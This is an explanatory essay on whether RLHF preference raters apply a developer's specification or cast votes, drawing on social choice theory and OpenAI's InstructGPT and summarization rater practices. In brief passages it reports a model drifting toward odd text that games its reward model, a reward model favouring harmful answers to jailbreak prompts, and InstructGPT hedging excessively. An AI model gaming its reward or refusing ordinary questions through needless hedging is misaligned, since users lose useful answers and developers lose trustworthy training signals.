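# Human preference raters: applying a developer's specification or casting votes?

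## How do human judgments train a language model, and what is an axiom of social choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Companies that build these models pay raters to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Raters seldom rely on taste alone, because the company usually gives them written guidelines that put its specification into a form they can apply. The specification is the company's account, only partly written down, of how the model should behave. Each recorded judgment that one answer is better than another is called a preference label, and training on thousands of these labels shapes what the model later writes.

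The chipmaker NVIDIA has released a set of over 40,000 such comparisons, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* along with the guidelines their raters used. One worked example in the guidelines has the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024", about the European football championship. The first answer is that Spain won on July 13 in Munich, and the second is that England won on July 14 in Berlin. Spain won on July 14 in Berlin, so the first answer contains two mistakes and the second contains one. But raters are supposed to weigh the overall impact of the mistakes, not their number. The user wanted to know who won, so a rater who follows the guidelines marks the Spanish answer as better.

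On the instrument view, that mark is a measurement, with some chance of error, of how well each answer meets NVIDIA's standard, and a colleague who picks England has misread the standard or the answers. On the voter view, the mark is a vote that expresses the rater's own preference, and a colleague who disagrees has a preference that also deserves to count in the result. The instrument view seems obvious for the football question, where the answer can be looked up. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* uses a harder case, in which two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and someone has to choose the better one with nothing to look up. Both kinds of label go through the same procedure, and some researchers have argued that this procedure amounts to an election and that its designers should borrow from the theory of elections.

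### From label to model

OpenAI used an influential version of the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

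Raters produced the labels in the second step. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. This saves time, since ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Other developers collect labels differently. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters independently judge each pair on a scale from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". They then averaged the three scores that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Lambert notes that whatever the format, nearly everyone trains on pairs with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

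From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. No rater ever supplied that number. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. Write *r*(*x*, *A*) for the score of answer *A* to prompt *x*. The formula, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

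$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* depends only on the difference between their scores. If *A* scores 1 point more than *B*, the probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the choices raters actually made and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible.

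Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 choose *A*. The best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. One explanation for the split is that *A* is the better answer by the company's standard and each rater has a 73% chance of noticing. Another is that nobody is mistaken, and 73 people want *A* while 27 want *B*. The formula assigns the same difference in both cases, and one round of labels on one pair cannot distinguish them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that standard RLHF methods assume something like the first case, in which human preferences reflect a single true reward function, with some noise. They add that if the raters want different things, fitting the reward model still aggregates their preferences, but does so without transparency.

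Real datasets rarely have 100 raters on a pair, so the reward model has to generalize, imperfectly, from many pairs that only a few raters each compared. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and about 70% of those made by the group left out.

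In the third step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges these answers. Left unchecked, the language model may drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

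$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the starting model, *y* is an answer that π writes, and the KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how much that movement costs.

A small β can turn a split among raters into something close to a single answer. The exact solution to the optimization problem multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and *r* is one point higher for *A* than for *B*. If β is 1, the trained model gives *A* rather than *B* 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.5, the figure is 88%. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, at which *B*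 would almost disappear if training reached the exact solution, though a real run may not.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same goal but fits the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The labels have large effects. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times bigger. Developers now use automatic checks where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and competitive programming. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback still matters for tasks where answers can't be verified, such as writing an engaging story.

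### Voters, alternatives and rules

Social choice theory is the study of procedures for turning many people's preferences or judgments into one collective result. Its basic setup has *voters*, a set of *alternatives* (candidates, policies, restaurants) and, for each voter, a *ranking* of the alternatives from best to worst. An *aggregation rule* takes everyone's rankings and returns a result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, distinguishes social welfare functions, which return a full collective ranking, from social choice functions, which return only a winner.

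The natural first idea is to take the alternatives two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet found the trouble with it in 1785. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) needs only three voters:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voter 1 ranks three alternatives in the order A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one each time, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This majority cycle leaves the group with no best alternative, although each voter's ranking is coherent. Numerical scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these nine pairwise judgments would give A, B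 and C the same score.

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. The cycle has none, but many elections do. The *Borda count*, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the same period, works by points. With four alternatives, a voter's top choice gets 3 points, the next gets 2, the next 1 and the last 0, and the highest total wins. The two ideas can disagree, as they do in an election of 21 voters that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through:

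| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Three reasonable-looking rules give three different winners from the same ballots. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. If each voter names only a favourite, A wins with 8 votes, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last of the four.

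### Axioms and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda argued over particular rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in 1951, started instead from properties that one might want a rule to have and asked which rules have them all. A property that a theorist requires of an aggregation rule is an *axiom*. Arrow's theorem uses five:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
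- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity* (economists call it weak Pareto). If every voter ranks one alternative above another, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the other voters want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the result orders A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B. Where voters place C makes no difference.

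The last axiom, independence, is the least intuitive. The Borda count violates it, as the 21-voter election shows. If the seven voters who ranked B, D, C, A switch to B, C, D, A, then C gains seven Borda points, overtakes B by 45 to 44, and wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about B versus C.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five axioms. With only two, majority voting satisfies them all, since a cycle needs at least three alternatives. With more, every familiar rule violates at least one axiom. Pairwise majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but the cycle shows that it cannot always produce a ranking. The Borda count always produces one but violates independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening independence as the general solution for aggregating rankings without dictators,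 oligarchies or vetoes. Another option is to collect more than rankings. Arrow's rules use no information about how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses rules that escape the theorem by letting voters grade the alternatives.

*Anonymity*, an axiom that is not on Arrow's list, requires the result to depend only on how many voters cast each ballot, so swapping ballots between voters changes nothing. It is a stronger requirement than non-dictatorship. A committee that counts its chair's ballot twice may have no dictator, but it violates anonymity.

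*Strategyproofness* requires that no voter can get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. The Borda count fails here too. In the altered election, C beats B by 45 to 44. If one of the seven voters whose true ranking is B, C, D, A alone submits B, D, A, C instead, C loses two points and B wins by 44 to 43. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots, without using chance, is either dictatorial or open to manipulation, provided at least three alternatives can win.

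Axioms of social choice are more open to dispute than axioms in geometry. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and whether one of them is reasonable depends on what the rule is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dividing a pie among people who are known to care only about the size of their own slice. Unrestricted domain would require the rule to handle people who want less pie for themselves. Since the group includes no such people, a rule that fails the axiom may still work well.

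## Why have researchers treated raters as voters?

The case for treating raters as voters starts from disagreement. Two careful people can understand the same two answers and still prefer different ones. A company that trains a single model on both people's labels has to combine many judgments into one set of scores, and any procedure for doing this is an aggregation rule, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, states that every training objective that learns from preferences "implicitly defines a collective decision rule" over the model's possible behaviors.

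The argument applies even if companies don't intend an election, because those that don't choose a rule for combining preferences will get one by accident. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, had already noted that RLHF practitioners take this step for granted. Practitioners presume that one model can represent many users, although economists disagree about whether different people's preferences can be added up at all. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also ask whether crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values, which matters because the voter view requires those values to make a good deal of difference to the ratings.

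*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual assumption of one true reward function fails for questions about how AI should behave, because people's values and priorities legitimately differ. If there is no single truth to estimate, a rule for combining preferences can't be judged by its accuracy. It has to be judged by axioms about how it treats the people whose preferences go into it.

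### Arrow, Sen and the search for a best rule

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule allows raters to align a model while respecting democratic norms, which Mishra takes to mean treating all raters the same. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because majority voting and the Borda count both treat every voter equally, though each violates a different one of Arrow's axioms. A developer who wants to treat raters equally has several rules to choose from, and no theorem determines which to use. Mishra's practical advice still holds, which is that each company should publish its rule in the model card, the document that describes a model at release, because two companies with identical raters could end up with different models if they combine labels differently.

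Mishra's second result comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person decides about his own reading, "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it", which beats "Prude reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so respecting their unanimous preference as well creates a cycle.

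Mishra infers from this that no democratically trained model can respect the private preferences of all its users, and that developers should build narrower models for particular groups. This conclusion goes further than Sen's theorem, which shows that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict and concerns a single outcome that everyone shares. Much of what a chatbot writes is not shared, since one user can ask for blunt answers and another for gentle ones. Sen's problem seems more relevant to behavior that is the same for everybody, such as which requests the model refuses.

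### Reward learning as a Borda count

Mishra asked which voting rule developers should use. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under some idealized conditions, developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model already use one, because the model ranks answers by their Borda count.

Suppose 100 raters have the following rankings of three answers:

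| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A is the first choice of a majority and beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the Borda totals are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C, so B wins. If every rater compares every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. The fitted model predicts that a rater will choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% chose A. Reinforcement learning with a small β then widens B's lead over A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person version in which red wins although three people rank blue first.

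Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins, added up over all its comparisons, equals its actual number. A higher score always goes with more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by total wins, as the Borda count does. Here B wins 140 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 120, so B scores higher.

Including C changes the outcome, although all 100 raters rank it below B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Every rater ranks B and C next to each other, so C could be a slightly worse rewording of B. Social choice theorists call such alternatives *clones*. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-duplicates may be common among chatbot answers, and that the Borda count handles them badly. There is still some case for B, because 40 raters rank A last and none rank B last.

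The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. The last assumption matters a lot in this example, because A would come first instead if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other two pairs. Whoever chooses which answers raters compare can therefore change the winner even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

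Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could also change the result, because the Borda count isn't strategyproof. If 21 of the 60 raters who want A pretend to like C better than B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120.

Siththaranjan and colleagues motivate their paper with the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave a poorer student unable to afford college. Comparisons record which answer each person prefers, but not how strongly. The researchers prove that no method can always rank the answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

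The researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but isn't available to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity and random errors. If the errors behave the same way for every answer, Bradley–Terry fitting still puts the answers in the right order. Differences in instructions are also hidden context, and they created the conflict in the paper's main experiment. In the dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the harmlessness labels and 25% for both sets mixed. The researchers reduced the 25% to 13% with a method that predicts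 a spread of scores for each answer and penalizes answers whose worst plausible score is low. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard method.

The Borda result therefore holds whether or not the labels reflect raters' own preferences. Calling the labels votes also assumes that raters disagree because they want different things and that what they want ought to count, neither of which the mathematics can establish.

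### Which axioms does Bradley–Terry fitting fail?

The Borda count satisfies unanimity, so a perfectly flexible reward model would never score an answer below one that every rater likes less. Ge and colleagues prove that a less flexible one can. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is roughly the case when a developer freezes most of a network and trains only its last layer. Under that assumption, Bradley–Terry fitting violates two axioms. The first, *Pareto optimality*, is another name for unanimity. The second, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can express it. The failures can occur even when every voter supplies a complete ranking, and they extend to a wide family of similar fitting methods.

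The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. With illustrative numbers, the answers could have these features:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Sixty percent of voters value both features equally and rank the answers a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other forty percent dislike feature 1, ignore feature 2, and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.26 on feature 1 and 0.02 on feature 2, which gives c a score of 0 and c′ a score just below 0, so the model ranks c higher. The model has only two weights, and the large disagreement over a, b and c determines them almost entirely, so the fit doesn't preserve the small preference that all the voters share.

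Without the restriction to fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting respects unanimity but still fails majority consistency. In the election with 60 and 40 raters, the majorities all fit the ranking A, B, C, but Bradley–Terry fitting returns B, A, C. Ge and colleagues propose a replacement that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, as far as the features allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would train a better chatbot.

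Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well despite failing such basic axioms because companies usually pay only one rater per comparison. Each comparison is then decided 1 to 0, so an answer's total wins equal its number of majority wins, and fitting the reward model finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. They call this "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money, and recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with a single majority label before training.

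This defense is weaker than it looks, because when each pair has only one label, that label may not match what most raters prefer. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs in the example with 60 and 40 raters. A wins both its contests 36% of the time, B wins both its contests 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% produce a cycle. The rule picks the winner according to the collected labels, so B is still the most likely winner. In the cyclic cases, unanimity also fails, because the fitted scores are equal even though the only label comparing B with C favors B.

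Axioms also don't measure how much harm a violation does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's comparisons. They compare the average satisfaction of real users with what the best possible model could achieve. In the worst cases, RLHF falls short by a factor that grows exponentially as users' choices follow their own preferences more reliably. An alternative method, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average, has a much smaller worst-case shortfall. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is more reassuring about RLHF. If raters compare answers from the same distribution that the model produces before RLHF, the trained model is nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. If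 the distributions differ, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers often sample answers from the model they are training, so the reassuring result probably describes ordinary practice better than the worst cases do.

### Who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it

Conitzer and colleagues turned these concerns into a research program. In a position paper that grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, they ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it.

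The paper says feedback should ideally come from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. Since a company can't ask all of them, it could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Existing projects have mostly hired whoever was available through crowdwork platforms and outsourcing firms. The paper also suggests letting people choose among comparisons, ratings such as "between 7 and 9", and written comments that a language model would translate into preferences.

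"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" proposes *reinforcement learning from collective human feedback*. In its simplest version, a jury replaces the single rater. Each juror ranks the answers to a prompt, an explicit rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the result. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer can then simulate ratings from a representative population and combine those, even if the actual raters were unrepresentative. This depends on the predictions being good and on the characteristics capturing what people disagree about.

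The paper lists three expected benefits: a fairer system, broader public acceptance, and better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something. The last benefit doesn't depend on seeing raters as voters. The paper is less committed to democratic norms than its title might suggest. It leaves open whether anonymity should apply, since a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters. Which axioms make sense for raters applying someone else's specification is a separate question, as is whether the public should vote on the specification itself.

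### Where an election and a reward model differ

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) also aim to bring the two fields together, but they identify several mismatches. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of answers to an unlimited number of prompts. Social choice theorists often assume that each voter ranks every candidate, but a rater compares only a few pairs, and two raters may not see the same ones. Raters may also not represent the wider population. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labor in those countries is cheap.

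The last mismatch is that an election only has to choose among the candidates who stood, while a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. The example with 60 and 40 raters avoids this difficulty because all three answers are on every ballot. In practice, the reward model predicts how raters would have judged a new answer from its resemblance to old ones. How the raters' judgments are combined therefore depends partly on which answers the network treats as similar, and no voting rule describes that part of the process.

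Dai and Fleisig adapt some voting axioms to RLHF. They restate unanimity so that it covers unseen answers and ignores tiny differences in score. Their version of Condorcet's condition averages how strongly people prefer one answer, whereas the original counts how many people prefer it, so one rater with intense feelings could outweigh two with mild ones. They see no clear equivalent of the rule that a majority's first choice must win, because RLHF isn't meant to pick a single winner. They worry less about strategyproofness than election theorists do, citing research on simpler machine learning systems in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially.

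Dai and Fleisig also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable, because not every decision has to satisfy all of the theorem's axioms. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that key moral decisions might call for majority rule. For language models, they distinguish preferences that a company can personalize from judgments that must apply to every user. The case for voting looks much stronger for those judgments than for a choice between two poems.

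### How people who train models responded

The best-documented response from a practitioner is Nathan Lambert's, and it is warm. Lambert trains openly released language models at the Allen Institute for AI and was one of the position paper's twelve authors. In *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert offered a "mea culpa" for not having known that whole subfields of economics study the problems of RLHF, and described being "totally humbled" by the Berkeley workshop. Lambert hoped that social choice theory would make developers more deliberate about how they use preference data, and suggested having raters fill in a short form about themselves so that a reward model could take account of who made each judgment. Lambert also admitted to still learning the material.

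Published responses from other named practitioners, favorable or sceptical, are hard to find, but there is clearer evidence that researchers have taken up these ideas. Stanford's textbook now covers Arrow's theorem and its implications for RLHF in the same lecture, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) presents the Borda result as established background.

Some of the doubts are about whether raters have preferences to aggregate. In his lecture, Lambert lists the conditions under which a single number can represent even one person's preferences, and says that essentially none of them hold in RLHF, partly because people's preferences drift while they are labeling. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answer questions without any real opinion, or construct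 one on the spot. They argue that researchers should find out whether labels express preferences before debating how to combine them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters in their analysis of two RLHF datasets, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent raters also tend to hold different views, removing those views might explain some of the change. But if much of it comes from people answering without an opinion, a fairer voting rule would not fix the problem.

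## What do developers tell raters to do?

A rater with no settled opinion about two answers can still follow the employer's instructions. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes the company's instructions, and the rest of the rater's job, in unusual detail. The paper is old for the field, but most companies keep their current practices private, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cites OpenAI's instructions as a popular example.

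### Recruitment and screening

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

Candidates first took a four-part test. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, in examples the researchers had already labeled. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. They wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking and an average grade of 6, but they used these as soft cutoffs and made the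 final choice subjectively.

Most of the test therefore measured how closely a candidate's judgment matched the researchers'. Someone who understood the answers but wanted different things from a chatbot could have scored as badly as someone careless. The researchers asked about cultural groups for a different reason. They wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive material aimed at many kinds of people, and for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group. In a voluntary survey that 19 raters answered, only 17% were American and about three-quarters were under 35, so the team was not a cross-section of the public.

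### The guidelines

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and its guidelines included examples of each. A helpful answer doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the premise rather than just calling the matter unclear. A harmless answer contains no violent content unless the user asked for it.

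These qualities can conflict, so OpenAI told raters to normally rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They could favor the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful but went wrong in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm the person using it, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, the guiding question was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task.

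That last question is about what the rater would like, but raters reach it only after several rules have failed to settle the matter, and they answer it while imagining a particular kind of conversation. Raters also had to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may guess wrong.

When OpenAI collected training labels, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those.

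Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes. One response is a lively advertisement, and the other declines to make the claim. A conscientious rater would probably choose the advertisement under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions, even though the rater's own views had not changed. It is therefore hard to see both labels as votes for what the rater wants.

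It is unknown how many labels would have flipped. Ouyang and colleagues say that the exact effect of different instructions on raters' labels, and on the finished model, needs more study. They suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge too much because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some of the factors involved.

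The researchers also revised their questions when raters couldn't answer them reliably. At first they asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this forced raters to speculate about how somebody might use the text. They replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class.

### Calibration and hard cases

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives more detail on what happened between hiring raters and trusting their labels. The project trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. In a previous project, raters and researchers had different ideas of quality, so the model produced summaries that the raters thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

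Stiennon and colleagues responded by keeping much closer control. Their stated goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they said they hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They plainly took the instrument view, at least for summaries.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of raters. They then drafted instructions for a larger team. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

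The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post and ending with whether it matched the post's style. Qualities nearer the top generally mattered more, but there were no firm rules for trading them off. Raters would learn to make those trade-offs "through practice and feedback", so part of the specification was not in the written guidelines.

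Before seeing the original post, each rater read two summaries and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The rater then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confidently they preferred one summary to the other.

Stiennon and colleagues handled hard cases through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls with individual raters. Ouyang and colleagues also answered questions about edge cases in a chat room. They amended the instructions when they turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, so a researcher's answer to one rater could become guidance for everyone.

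### Checking and removal

Most summary comparisons went to a single rater, so the researchers drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool and compared the raters' answers. They also occasionally did the task themselves and showed raters their disagreements. They kept the good raters throughout the project and fired the lowest-performing ones.

They also watched for "labeler drift", a gradual change in the criteria that raters apply. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries written by people and summaries by the same baseline model. A change in how often raters chose the model's summaries would have suggested that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

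Stiennon and colleagues found, however, that leaving out the labels of raters with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and most of their other attempts to filter the data made it less accurate. Even labels that raters gave with low confidence were better than no labels. Perhaps noisy labels still contain useful information and the reward model needed as much data as possible. The result gives little support to the idea that the raters who disagreed most contributed only mistakes.

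Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting several labels for each comparison could have helped them find areas where raters disagree and where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

### How often did people agree?

If raters are applying a common standard, those who know the standard well should usually give the same label. Two people who flip coins to choose between two answers agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's figures are well above that, but they come in a surprising order:

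| Project | Whose labels | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters who supplied no training data, with each other | 77.3% |
| Summaries | Researchers, with each other | 73% |
| Summaries | Raters, with researchers | 77% |

In a very simple version of the instrument view, every pair has a right answer and each person finds it with the same probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 73% of the time, each person is right about 84% of the time. If they agree 77.3% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time.

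On this reading, the unscreened raters were more accurate than those OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers, which would be an odd result of screening. The gap is larger than the margins of error Ouyang and colleagues report, which are 1.5 points for the screened raters and 1.3 for the others.

More likely, the simple version is wrong. Some pairs are much harder to compare than others. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The unscreened InstructGPT raters supplied no training labels, so they may have seen an easier mix of answers. They could also have agreed for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's standard, such as a shared liking for longer answers. The 77.3% figure measures how often these raters agreed with each other, not with the researchers,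 so it can't show which of them were applying the standard correctly.

The researchers' 73% agreement with each other is a bigger problem, because the project defined a good summary by their judgments. When two researchers chose different summaries, no rater could agree with both. The raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other, although the margins of error (2 and 4 points) are too wide to show which rate was higher. A rater who disagreed with one researcher might have misapplied the standard or applied it as another researcher would.

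The instrument view can still hold despite this disagreement if the standard is what the researchers would settle on after thinking the case through, and a single researcher's first choice is an imperfect measure of it. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights or unclear criteria. But people who discuss a case may also defer to one another, and the discussed comparisons may have differed from the rest in other ways.

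Taking the most common label from three raters also raised agreement with the researchers' own choices, from 72% to 77%. The increase could be explained by each rater making some independent mistakes, or by the researchers happening to share the majority's taste.

InstructGPT's screened raters gave different labels on more than a quarter of comparisons. Confusing instructions don't seem to explain this, at least judging by a satisfaction survey. All 19 raters who answered it agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

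### Whose preferences did OpenAI train on?

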